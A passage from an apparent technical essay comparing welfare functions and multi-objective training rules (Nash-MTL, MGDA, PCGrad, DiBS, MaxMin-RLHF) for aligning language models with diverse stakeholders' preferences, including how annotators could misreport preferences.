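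C √[(r² + (d r² log d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n],

where M is the number of parties and n is the number of comparisons from each. C is larger when the comparisons cover the best policy's answers poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The term with d shrinks as M grows, because the parties share the work of finding the dimensions they have in common.

The bound has the same form for the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian functions, so statistical difficulty is no reason to prefer one of them, at least in this model. A nearly optimal policy under the Nash function is also nearly Pareto optimal.

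A simulation tested the method with 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts and nine possible answers. Half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. The new method's shortfall decreased as data accumulated, while two pooled models kept a substantial shortfall throughout. One of the pooled models gave every party the same total weight, so unequal participation was not the only cause. A single reward couldn't represent three clusters with different preferences. Although the policy was trained for Nash welfare, it also scored higher on utilitarian and egalitarian welfare than the pooled model that weighted all comparisons equally. However, the simulated parties satisfied the method's assumptions, and the test did not involve a language model.

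No reward can represent some preferences, such as those of a person who prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For such cases, Zhong and colleagues average the parties' preferences over each pair of answers and look for a von Neumann winner, a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats on average. If the averaged preferences form a cycle with equal margins, the winner gives each of the three answers a chance of one third. Requiring a deterministic answer would leave some majority with a justified complaint, because they would prefer another answer.

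### Utilitarianism with a floor

A developer can compromise between maximizing total utility and maximizing the minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximize the total on the condition that nobody's utility falls below a set floor. They prove that this gives the same result as maximizing a weighted sum in which the people at the floor get extra weight.

In the running example, minimizing the plain sum leads to x = 5, where A's loss is 12.5. If the developer requires A's loss to be at most 8, the allowed point with the lowest sum is x = 4. A weighted sum leads to the same point if A's weight is 1.5 and B's is 1, so the limit has the same effect as adding 0.5 to A's weight. The developer chooses the limit and computes the weight from it, which is easier to explain to A than a weight of 1.5 chosen in advance.

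The higher the floor on each person's utility, the more egalitarian the rule. A very low floor has no effect, which leaves ordinary utilitarianism. The highest floor that everyone can reach at once gives the egalitarian rule, with total utility used to break ties. A natural choice in between is the utility a person would get from a model that chooses at random.

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the effects for 2,387 annotators who had compared language-model answers. Under both the utilitarian optimum and pooled RLHF, some annotators were worse off than with random choices. A floor eliminated these losses but lowered average welfare, and raising the floor lowered it further. A few annotators accounted for this decrease. The calculation represents each answer by 15 features and uses estimated preferences, so the floor protects people only as far as those features capture what they care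 about.

### From consensus statements to target sets

Language-model training has used stated welfare functions since at least 2022. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked people to write their opinions on moral and political questions. A 70-billion-parameter model drafted statements that a group with different opinions might all accept. A reward model predicted how much each member would like each draft, and a welfare function combined the predictions to rank the drafts. The researchers used a family of averages that ranges from utilitarian to egalitarian, so they could vary how much inequality in approval counted against a draft.

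Participants preferred the resulting statements to those from a prompted model more than 70 percent of the time, and to the best human-written opinions more than 65 percent of the time. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the process, those members were more likely to disagree with the statement. This suggests that the statements depended on the views of the particular people in the group and weren't just bland enough to please anyone.

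Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the egalitarian rule without party labels in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Their algorithm infers groups from patterns in the comparisons, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to raise the lowest group's expected reward. They reported that win rates rose over ordinary RLHF by more than 16 percent on average and by more than 33 percent for minority groups, without harm to majority groups. Inferring groups is useful when nobody recorded who the annotators were, but the inferred groups are clusters of similar answers. A community whose members disagree may be split among several clusters, in which case the rule does not protect it as a group.

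Both methods need new computation when the welfare function changes. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, reduce this cost by turning the welfare function into a target. The developer picks a function from the same family and a level c, and the target set contains every combination of expected rewards whose welfare is at least c. The algorithm then repeats a short cycle:

1. Estimate the current expected rewards.
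2. Find the nearest point in the target set.
3. Use the direction to that point as the weights of an ordinary weighted sum, and find the best model for this sum.

Suppose the rule is egalitarian, c is 1, and the current rewards are 0.9 and 0.3. The nearest point in the target set is (1, 1), so the shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.7 and the weights are 0.125 and 0.875. These weights are proportional to the shortfalls in reward, whereas MGDA's weights depend on the gradients and can favor whoever is already doing well.

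The third step needs no new training once the developer has one model for each objective. For a weighted sum of rewards, the probability that the best model gives an answer is proportional to the product of the separate models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its objective's weight. Xiong and Singh prove that the theoretical version of their method approaches the smallest possible distance from the target as data and cycles increase. The theorem applies to a random mixture of the models from all the cycles, so its guarantee also concerns expected rewards before a model is drawn.

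They tested a practical version with Llama-2-7B and separate reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. For harmlessness and helpfulness, with a welfare function halfway between the utilitarian and Nash rules, this version came closer to the target than two weighted-sum methods at all five weight settings. For harmlessness and humor, it nearly tied with the better of those two methods at three of the five settings.

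The comparison with egalitarian RLHF is more mixed than their description of "stable and better performance" suggests:

| Objectives | Xiong and Singh's rewards | Max-min RLHF's rewards | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and humor | 1.097 and 1.297 | 1.530 and 1.146 | Max-min RLHF |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 0.034 and 0.497 | −0.135 and 0.393 | Xiong and Singh |

A further test aimed to satisfy two groups with different welfare functions. The new method came closer to the joint target in seven of ten cases and a variant of max-min RLHF in the other three, but the results have no error bars. The groups were also only two formulas applied to the same rewards. In this framework, groups can disagree about how much harmlessness matters but not about what is harmful, so a minority that considers blunt medical advice harmful still has no way to express that.

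### When nobody has settled on a rule

Stating the rule requires choosing one, and the people involved may be unable to agree on it. Kim and colleagues suggest computing a small portfolio of policies instead of a single policy. For every welfare function in the family of averages, from egalitarian to utilitarian, at least one policy in the portfolio must achieve a fraction α of the best possible welfare.

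A small portfolio is enough because any given policy's average can only rise as the rule moves from the minimum toward the mean. The algorithm starts near the egalitarian end and finds the best policy there. Since this policy's score can't fall as the rule changes, it stays at least α times the best attainable score until the best score has grown by a factor of 1/α. The algorithm then adds a new policy. If the largest possible reward is κ times the smallest, the best score can grow by a factor of at most κ across all the rules, so the number of policies is at most roughly ln κ / ln(1/α). With κ = 10, this is about 22 for α = 0.9 and about 3 for α = 0.5. The bound doesn't grow with the number of stakeholders.

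The portfolios were even smaller in experiments. One experiment chose which women in an Indian health program should get calls from health workers, with rewards that prioritized different social groups. A single policy achieved at least 92 percent of the best welfare under every rule, and a portfolio of two achieved 98 percent. In a simulated allocation of disaster aid to 12 clusters of neighborhoods, a portfolio of four achieved 99.8 percent. Both times, the algorithm chose from a fixed list of trained policies. Kim and colleagues did not test it on language models.

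Stakeholders may still prefer one policy to another when the score is high. Utilities of (9, 1) and (5, 5) are equally good by the utilitarian standard, but A and B would both care which one they got. The portfolio is most useful for showing a committee what each group would receive under a few different policies, which is easier to discuss than the exponent in a formula.

### Party labels and comparable rewards

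A gradient rule will run on any list of losses, whatever they represent, but the methods in this section require knowing whose preferences each reward describes. There is evidence that this matters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* collected 27,375 ratings of language-model answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated answers 27.9 percent higher for emotional awareness than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher on the same measure than White participants did. Models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently.

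Decisions about how to record and combine the ratings also had large effects. Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity more than training on majority votes, and five-point scales reduced it about 22 percent more than yes-or-no ratings. A developer who takes majority votes within each party therefore applies a welfare function of sorts before applying the stated one.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model predict most people's choices, because collecting enough data from every party is expensive, and uses a welfare function to decide which comparisons a human should label. Each person's utility is the accuracy of the labels that represent them. A comparison gets priority if a human label would correct a large expected error, if the developer has given that person extra weight, or if the person's existing labels are inaccurate. Under the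 more egalitarian of the paper's two main settings, someone whose labels have an accuracy score of 0.6 gets about 2.7 times the priority of someone with a score of 0.8, other things being equal.

With that setting and true labels for 20 percent of the comparisons, models closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap in predictive accuracy between training on AI labels alone and on true labels alone. The "people" in these experiments were written profiles with synthetic preferences, so the savings with real annotators may differ. Accurate labels also don't guarantee a good outcome for the person they describe, since the final model still has to balance people's conflicting preferences.

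Rewards that are comparable across groups are harder to obtain than party labels. If men use lower numbers on a toxicity scale but see the same amount of toxicity, their ratings need rescaling. If they mind the same answers less, rescaling would erase a real difference. The ratings alone don't show which is true. A group that gives low scores to everything would look worst off, and an egalitarian rule would give it priority.

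*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) raises the same problem for preferences inferred from behavior. Doubling someone's reward function doesn't change which policy is best for that person, so observing their choices can't reveal the correct scale. But it can change which policy maximizes the sum or the minimum of everyone's rewards, and therefore which policy is chosen for the group.

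Alamdari and colleagues avoid the need for a common unit of utility by using votes. For each person, they rank a policy by the fraction of all possible policies that the person likes less. A version of the Borda count adds up these fractions. Another rule gives groups a veto in proportion to their size, so that 60 percent of the people can rule out 60 percent of the policies. Under these rules, a slight preference can count as much as a strong one, and the ranks depend on which policies are possible. The calculations are also difficult, and the method applies to decision problems with a finite list of situations and actions, which are far simpler than a language model.

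Even with good data and a common scale, someone has to decide who the parties are. Zhong and colleagues take as given the list of parties, their weights and which of their preferences are admissible. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting weights and floors concentrates power in whoever sets them, but note that pooled RLHF already sets weights through its choice of labelers. A developer who states a welfare function has to write those weights down, so an excluded group can at least see that its weight is zero.

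## Where the rules part: loss units, starting points and final results

Of the five training rules, only the weighted sum has an explicit objective to maximize. The other four can sensibly be read as applying a welfare function only if the losses are in units that the function can use and the rule ranks finished models from better to worse. A change of units affects the rules very differently, and three of the five do not rank finished models.

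### What each welfare function has to compare

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how to combine people's rankings of several alternatives into one social ranking. He wanted a method that works for any preferences, respects unanimous ones, and ranks any two alternatives only by how people rank those two. Economists call the last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from Nash's axiom of the same name. With three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always decide, meets all these conditions.

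Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when preferences are given as utility numbers, if each person's unit and zero are arbitrary. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) restates both theorems and describes how Sen then looked for a way to avoid the impossibility by comparing utilities between people. Under Arrow's conditions, a developer who knows every stakeholder's loss function exactly, but can't compare losses across stakeholders, is therefore no better off than one who knows only the stakeholders' rankings.

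d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out which rule follows from which kind of comparison. They list the changes to the utility numbers that carry no information and require the social ranking to ignore them. In every case, they also require Arrow's independence condition and a Pareto condition. The last two rows of the table add anonymity, which means that it doesn't matter who has which utility.

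| What is comparable | Changes the ranking must ignore | Rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A different increasing transformation for each person | Dictatorship |
| Gains | A different constant added for each person, and one common change of unit | Sum |
| Levels | The same increasing transformation for everyone | Leximin |

Deriving leximin, the version of maximin that breaks ties by the next worst-off, takes two more conditions. People who are indifferent between all the alternatives must not affect the result, and the rule must not be leximax, which gives priority to the best-off. The sum also satisfies both conditions, so the only real difference between the two sets of axioms is what the planner can compare.

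Leximax has to be ruled out by a separate condition, because being able to identify the worst-off person does not commit a planner to helping that person. Uncertainty weighting, which favors objectives with low losses, resembles leximax but is milder. Roberts (2006) adds that even when both levels and differences are comparable, the feasible rules must be insensitive to a range of distributional issues.

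Nash's rule needs neither comparison, yet it is not a dictatorship. Baccelli's analysis suggests that this is possible because ratios of gains can still be compared between people. Changing a person's unit and zero leaves the ratio of two of that person's gains unchanged, and ranking outcomes by the product of gains requires only such ratios. But the rule violates Arrow's independence condition, because its ranking of two outcomes also depends on a third, the disagreement point.

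The sum can be made independent of units in a similar way. Relative utilitarianism scales each person's utilities so that the worst available outcome is 0 and the best is 1, then adds them. On the line between the two ideals in the running example, it chooses x = 5 in any units. But suppose the developer can no longer build models with x above 8. A's losses now range from 0 to 32 and B's from 2 to 50, and the rule chooses x = 4. Removing models that the rule had not chosen therefore moves the result toward A's ideal.

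Baccelli notes that a weighted product of utilities satisfies all of Arrow's conditions if utilities have a meaningful zero but no common unit. Uncertainty weighting is a rule of this kind if 1/L counts as the utility of a stakeholder with loss L, so a rule that needs very little information can still favor stakeholders who are already well served.

### The same preferences in other units

Multiplying B's loss by 9 doesn't change B's preferences. Squaring B's loss is a more drastic change, but it still ranks all models in the same order for B. The table shows where each run from (2, 5) ends, assuming small steps, and includes the rule that minimizes the largest final loss for comparison.

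| Rule | Original losses | B's loss times 9 | B's loss squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Smallest possible worst loss | 5 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| PCGrad | 3.6 | 4.95 | 5.2 |
| Nash-MTL | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| MGDA | 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying B's loss by 9 moves the egalitarian rule for final losses toward B and moves MGDA toward A. The egalitarian rule protects the task with the highest loss, so it helps B more when B's loss is larger. The multiplication also lengthens B's gradient, which makes B appear to gain a lot from every step, so MGDA shifts weight to A. At the start of the run, MGDA gives A all the weight. In the original units, B's loss falls only from 44.5 to about 42.3, while A's falls from 14.5 to 0.3.

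This also gives stakeholders a reason to misreport their losses. B benefits from exaggerating its loss under the plain sum but from understating it under MGDA, where dividing B's loss by 9 would move the result from x = 2 to about 4.7.

Like the sum, MGDA requires gains to be comparable across tasks, but not levels, because adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its gradient. Uncertainty weighting is unaffected by a loss's units, but some other order-preserving changes can alter its result. Because it uses the logarithm of each loss, raising a loss to a power multiplies that task's weight by the exponent, so squaring B's loss doubles B's influence. For a run starting at (2, 5), squaring isn't quite enough to change the outcome, but cubing B's loss makes the run end at B's ideal instead of A's.

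Nash-MTL does best on this test. Its exact step does not depend on the lengths of the gradients, which is a stronger invariance than Nash's axiom about units requires.

The drawback of this extra invariance is that no algorithm that uses only directions can find the Nash bargaining solution for every standard problem, as *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) proves. The paper's example has one parameter between 0 and 1, losses of x² and (x − 1)², and a disagreement loss of 1 for each party. Nash's solution is x = 1/2. Replacing x² by x⁴ moves it to about 0.6, although each party's preferred direction stays the same at every point. An algorithm that uses only directions can't distinguish the two problems, so it must get at least one of them wrong. The same holds for Nash-MTL, so its steps need not produce the Nash solution for the run as a whole.

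### DiBS and what replaces intensity

Gupta and colleagues respond by giving up on the Nash solution and defining a new one that needs only directions. Their direction-based bargaining solution, DiBS, gives each party a pull of length one toward lower loss and multiplies it by the distance between the current model and that party's ideal:

d = |θ − θ₁*| g₁/|g₁| + … + |θ − θₘ*| gₘ/|gₘ|,

where θ is the current model and θᵢ* is party i's ideal. Parties far from their ideals pull harder. If the losses are strongly convex and smooth and the step sizes shrink suitably, DiBS converges to Pareto stationary points. It also treats the parties symmetrically.

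In the running example, distance times direction is the vector from the ideal to the model, which is the original gradient. DiBS therefore descends the sum of the original losses and ends at x = 5 from any start, even if B's loss is multiplied by 9, squared or cubed.

A mediator can estimate the directions by asking people which of two options they prefer. Gupta and colleagues tested this with ten simulated investors who shared a fund of 5 to 50 stocks. The estimates improved with more comparisons, and larger portfolios required more comparisons. In another test, ten agents chose positions in a plane. Squaring half the agents' losses while keeping their signs shifted the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions in favor of those agents, while DiBS's solution stayed balanced.

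Like Nash's rule, DiBS ignores intensity. It chooses the midpoint even if moving from x = 10 to x = 5 barely raises B's loss while moving from 0 to 5 raises A's enormously. It uses distance in parameter space instead, which is a questionable substitute in a neural network. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output the same but changes all the distances, so DiBS depends on the arbitrary units of the parameters instead of those of the losses.

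*Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* introduces DiBS-MTL, the version for neural networks. Nobody knows each objective's ideal parameters in a large network, so at the start of each update the method replaces them with points the same small, fixed distance from the current parameters, one in each objective's downhill direction. The simplest version then takes a single step, which amounts to scaling each gradient to length one and adding them up.

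This loses the feature that made DiBS fair. Gupta and colleagues warn against adding scaled gradients. In their one-parameter example, the two scaled gradients cancel everywhere between the ideals, so training that starts there never moves. With two objectives, the one-step version of DiBS-MTL moves in the same direction as Nash-MTL, so it ends at x ≈ 2.98 in the running example, not at 5. Taking several steps per update doesn't help on the line between the ideals, because the first step is zero. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* criticizes IMTL-G, the equal-projection method, for stopping at such lopsided points and notes that DiBS would return the balanced one, which is true of the original DiBS but not of the version for neural networks.

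### How DiBS-MTL performed

The main experiment trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks and transformed the reward for one task at a time. For reaching, the reward r became r⁴ with its original sign kept. For opening a window it became eʳ, and for inserting a peg it became (5 + r)⁴. The table shows the percentage of all ten tasks that the robot completed, averaged over ten random seeds. A dash means training became unstable and produced no usable result.

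| Method | No change | Reaching | Window | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step DiBS-MTL | 89 | 85 | 92 | 70 |
| FAMO | 92 | 70 | 83 | 57 |
| Plain sum | 85 | 48 | 20 | 23 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 83 | 65 | – | 42 |
| CAGrad | 95 | 69 | – | – |
| FairGrad | 95 | 29 | – | – |
| Nash-MTL | 97 | – | – | – |

DiBS-MTL was the most robust method by a clear margin, although four others did better with the original rewards. Its results still varied between the columns, from 70 to 92 percent. One reason is that transforming rewards isn't the same as transforming losses. The robot maximizes its total reward over time, and raising each reward to the fourth power can reverse which behavior has the higher total. Rewards of 3 and 3 have a higher total than 4 and 1 before the change (6 against 5) but a lower one after it (162 against 257). The paper acknowledges that the transformed losses may not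 preserve the original order. The experiment therefore shows a useful resistance to badly scaled rewards, but it doesn't test the exact invariance.

Nash-MTL's failure is surprising, because its exact step doesn't depend on the scale of each gradient. In a second test with two parameters, which replaced one loss L with L⁴ but kept the sign of L, Nash-MTL again shifted toward the transformed objective, while a five-step version of DiBS-MTL did not. At L = −20, this change makes the gradient 32,000 times as long. Navon and colleagues use a solver that only approximates the solution, and it may fail when gradient lengths differ this much. The experiments didn't examine the cause, but a property proved for a rule may not hold for the program that implements it.

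On standard benchmarks with ordinary losses, DiBS-MTL was competitive. The ten-step version had the best average on the indoor scenes of NYU-v2, 4.7 percent better than separate models. On Cityscapes, it was 23.3 percent worse than separate models, while the best method was 12.9 percent worse.

DiBS-MTL's first place on the QM9 molecules depends on a poor result for Nash-MTL. The ten-step version of DiBS-MTL had an average drop of 67.4 percent, against 165.1 percent for Nash-MTL in the same table. Navon and colleagues had reported a drop of only 62.0 percent for Nash-MTL, which would have put it ahead of DiBS-MTL. In the newer table, Nash-MTL's errors are within about 3 percent of the plain sum's on all 11 properties, so its weights probably hardly adapted in that run.

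### Where the runs end

Suppose two training runs end at x = 3 and x = 4, and the developer has to release one of the models. Under the plain sum, x = 4 is better because its total loss is 26, compared with 29 at x = 3. Uncertainty weighting ranks x = 3 higher because the product of the losses is lower there, about 110 compared with 144. Each method descends its own fixed function of the losses, which can score any model regardless of how it was trained.

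MGDA, PCGrad and Nash-MTL provide no such score. Each evaluates a step by its effect on the current model, and all three stop at either x = 3 or x = 4 because no step from either point helps both stakeholders. These rules can lead a model to the line, but they don't rank the points on it.

The final x of a run then depends on its starting point. The table gives the final x for four starting points, and the final losses for the usual one.

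| Rule | From (2, 5) | Losses of A and B | From (2, 1) | From (2, 10) | From (8, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5 | 12.5 and 12.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0 | 0 and 50 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| MGDA | 2 | 2 and 32 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Nash-MTL | 2.98 | 4.4 and 24.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| PCGrad | 3.6 | 6.5 and 20.4 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

MGDA keeps the first parameter, the only one A and B disagree about, at its initial value. Under Nash-MTL and PCGrad, the final result also depends on where the second parameter starts, even though A and B agree that it should be zero. The further the model starts from the line, the longer both stakeholders can gain together, and the closer these two rules bring the model to the middle. Starting further from the line therefore helps B, even though it raises both initial losses. Under PCGrad, starting at (2, 10) instead of (2, 1) lowers B's final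 loss from about 30.6 to 16.4.

The result of uncertainty weighting also depends on the starting point, but only because its function has two equally good minima. Plain sums can have the same problem in neural networks, where the losses aren't convex, but a developer can repeat the training and keep the model with the lowest sum. MGDA's rule gives a developer no basis for choosing between x = 2 from one run and x = 8 from another.

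The effect may be hard to notice in practice. Repeated runs of Nash-MTL reached similar tradeoffs in Shamsian and colleagues' test with two digits, presumably because randomly initialized networks don't favor either digit. But a developer who fine-tunes a language model usually starts every run from the same pretrained model. If that model is already closer to A's ideal, every run will share the bias, and comparing runs would not reveal it.

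A developer can remove part of the ambiguity by scoring each task's total gain since the start of training. As long as the baseline stays fixed, the developer can rank finished models by the smallest gain or by the product of the gains. MGDA roughly follows the first rule and Nash-MTL the second. PCGrad has no obvious counterpart.

### Weights fitted after the fact

A defender of these methods could reply that every result they reach is utilitarian for some set of weights. At a Pareto stationary point, some weighted sum of the gradients is zero, and if the losses are convex, the point minimizes the sum of losses with those weights. Hu and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for any run with convex losses in which no step raises any loss, there are weights for which the weighted sum of losses approaches its minimum, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of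 steps.

When MGDA starts from (2, 5), it gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2 at every step, so the run is identical to minimizing a sum with those fixed weights. If it had started from (8, 5), the weights would have been 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The weights depend on the starting point, and no one decided that A should count four times as much as B.

Other principles fit just as well. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a classical theorem about minimizing the largest *weighted* loss, with each loss measured from that objective's best value. An outcome is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for every objective, exactly when it solves this problem for some weights. The theorem doesn't need convexity, so it covers compromises that minimizing a weighted sum can't reach. At x = 2, the losses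 are 2 and 32, so the result is egalitarian if A's loss counts 16 times as much as B's. The same result comes from a single Nash bargain over final losses if A has four times B's bargaining power. Since one outcome can be made to fit three principles, the fit is not evidence that the algorithm follows any of them.

Fitted weights also depend on the units of the losses. Multiplying B's loss by 9 leaves Nash-MTL's final result at x ≈ 2.98 but lowers B's fitted weight from 0.30 to 0.045.

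Economists have argued about a similar practice. In 1960 Takashi Negishi proved that, under standard assumptions, a competitive market equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to how much an extra dollar would raise their utility. Since a dollar usually matters less to the rich, they get higher weights.

Suppose a rich region has an income of 90, a poor region has 10, and each region's utility is the logarithm of its income. With equal weights, the best division of the total is 50 and 50. With the Negishi weights, which are 0.9 and 0.1, the best division is 90 and 10, which is what the regions already have.

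Some models of the economics of climate change use Negishi weights for this reason. Without them, the policy that maximizes global welfare would include large transfers from rich to poor regions, and the results on emissions would be hard to separate from those on redistribution. Critics, including the economist Elizabeth Stanton, object that the weights preserve the existing distribution of income, and that most people who use the models don't know about this assumption.

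The criticism also applies to fitted training weights. MGDA's weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reproduce A's initial advantage much as Negishi weights reproduce the rich region's income. Climate modelers at least choose their weights deliberately and calculate them before drawing conclusions. In multi-task training, the developer doesn't know the weights without computing the stakeholders' gradients at the end of the run.

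## Are these rules defensible when people disagree?

Fitted weights can describe the result of almost any training run, but they don't justify that result to the people who have to live with the model. A justification has to answer at least six questions:

- Do the objectives stand for people, or for qualities of an answer?
- Does it matter how many people share an objective?
- From which model does the developer measure gains, and whom does that model already favor?
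- Can people get a better result by misreporting their preferences?
- Does the rule protect preferences that deserve no protection?
- Could the developer publish the rule and defend it to those who lose?

### Parties: fairness to people and fairness to honesty

Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe alignment as dividing a model's limited capacity fairly among aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. But an aim can't be treated unfairly, so if a model improves less in honesty than in helpfulness, only the people who read its answers or bear the consequences could have a complaint.

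Most of the rules lose part of their justification when the objectives are qualities of an answer, such as honesty or conciseness. A veto like PCGrad's protects people from changes they haven't accepted, but honesty can't accept a change. Nash's rule needs a fallback for each party if bargaining fails, and conciseness has none. Priority for the worst-off party matters because somebody has to live in that position, but a reader gets all the qualities of an answer together and may give up some brevity for accuracy.

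A weighted sum suits that kind of trade. Rawls objected that utilitarianism takes a way of choosing that makes sense for one person and applies it to a whole society. His objection doesn't apply when one reader balances accuracy against brevity. Existing practice is nearly the opposite, since developers apply MGDA and its relatives to qualities like these, while ordinary RLHF pools the preferences of different people.

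The case for the sum assumes that values can be traded off against one another at some rate. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) points out that many value pluralists deny this, and that most of machine learning is incompatible with their view.

A quality can also stand in for people, as harmlessness partly does for those who never compare answers, such as the target of a scam that a model helps to write. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that ethical principles could act as voters that rank a model's answers. People could choose the principles in an earlier vote, and treating the principles equally would then carry out their decision. Without such a vote, the developer decides how many principles there are, which matters because splitting helpfulness into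 three similar objectives triples its weight in an equal sum.

### Numbers: group size and duplicates

Vári-Kakas and colleagues illustrate MGDA with four objectives whose gradients point roughly the same way, such as helpfulness and instruction following, and a fifth that conflicts with them, such as harmlessness. Equal weights favor the four, while MGDA finds a step that helps all five. That seems right if the four objectives all measure the same quality, but if each represents a different person, it is less clear why four people should count no more than one.

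Suppose again that nine people share B's ideal and one has A's. The sum gives each person the same influence, which is the best democratic argument for it, but it leaves A far worse off than before training. MGDA protects A but gives the other nine only as much influence as one person. Under PCGrad and Nash-MTL, a larger group has more influence, but A still gains something. Uncertainty weighting is erratic, because B's side goes from losing everything with one member to winning everything with nine.

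Conitzer and colleagues discuss false-name-proof rules, under which nobody can benefit from taking part through several accounts. Copies of an objective don't affect MGDA, so a company that registers a thousand accounts with its own preferences gains nothing over registering one. Under the sum, each extra account would give the company more influence, unless the developer verifies identities. However, MGDA gives even a single account so much influence that one fake participant can do serious damage, as the attacker in the federated experiment did.

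Duplicate answers can also distort an objective before any gradient rule applies. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52 percent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. When the Chinese restaurant's two floors appear as separate options, its supporters split evenly between them, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 percent.

Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, and these near-copies can change the result of a Borda count, which pooled reward training resembles. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding a near-duplicate should not change the learned reward much. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues explain that standard reward training fails this requirement, and that a developer can meet it by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. The developer then has to choose how to measure similarity.

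### Baseline: the model from which gains start

MGDA, PCGrad and Nash-MTL protect what stakeholders already have. This is most defensible when training updates a model that people use. If they would otherwise keep the current version, they have good reason to reject a replacement that serves them worse.

The defense is weaker for a first release. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that many language models lean toward male, White, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives. A group with those views may start close to its ideal, as A does, and the three rules tend to preserve that lead. The weighted sum needs no baseline, which is a clear advantage when the pretrained model is biased.

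A developer also has to choose between several possible baselines, because alignment itself shifts a model's views. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with the answers of national populations, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions match:

| Model | United States, before alignment | United States, after | Japan, before | Japan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
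| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

Alignment moved both models away from both populations by similar amounts, so these numbers are better evidence of narrowing than of favoritism toward one country. The UltraFeedback experiment measures gains relative to an instruction-tuned model, so it treats any earlier narrowing as part of the status quo.

In the running example, a neutral start would remove most of the disagreement between the rules. From (5, 5), which is equally far from both ideals, MGDA, PCGrad and Nash-MTL all end at x = 5, as the plain sum does. But to choose a neutral start, someone has to decide when two stakeholders are equally well off, which requires comparing their losses. Nash-MTL otherwise avoids that comparison.

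### Manipulation: who benefits from a false report

Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating an answer from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the others give it a 6, so the average is 5 if the first person rates honestly. By reporting 0 instead, that person pulls the average down to 4, which is closer to their own view. The median would be 6 either way.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a method strategyproof if no participant can do better by reporting falsely than by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. They show that neither maximizing the total reward nor maximizing the minimum reward is strategyproof.

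In their example for the minimum, an answer has two features, detail and caution. The first person values only detail, and the second values both equally.

| | Detail | Caution | First person's reward | Second person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The minimum is higher for answer 1. But if the first person pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, their apparent reward for answer 1 drops to zero. The rule then picks answer 2, which they actually prefer.

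The training rules differ in how they respond to exaggeration. Suppose A, whose real ideal is at x = 0, claims that it is at x = −10. Starting from (2, 5), the runs end here:

| Rule | A reports honestly | A exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5 | 0 |
| PCGrad | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Nash-MTL | 2.98 | 1.8 |
| MGDA | 2 | 2 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0 | 10 |

Under the plain sum, A gets exactly what it wants. B can respond by exaggerating in the other direction, and the result then depends on who exaggerates more. PCGrad and Nash-MTL limit the benefit of exaggerating because their steps must not harm B. The result stays above about 0.6 with PCGrad and 1.3 with Nash-MTL, however far along the line A places its claimed ideal.

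With uncertainty weighting, exaggeration hurts A because it raises A's reported loss, which lowers A's weight. People do better by pretending to be more satisfied than they are. If B claimed an ideal of 3.9 instead of 10, the run would end at 3.9, and B's real loss would be 18.6 instead of 50.

MGDA is less robust than it looks in the table. Shrinking a reported loss still helps whoever reports it, and A can also misreport its ideal value for the second parameter, on which A and B actually agree. If A claims an ideal of (0, 0.82), the run ends near (1.65, 0.69), which lowers A's real loss from 2 to 1.6 and raises B's from 32 to 35.1. Moving the second parameter back to zero would then reduce both real losses.

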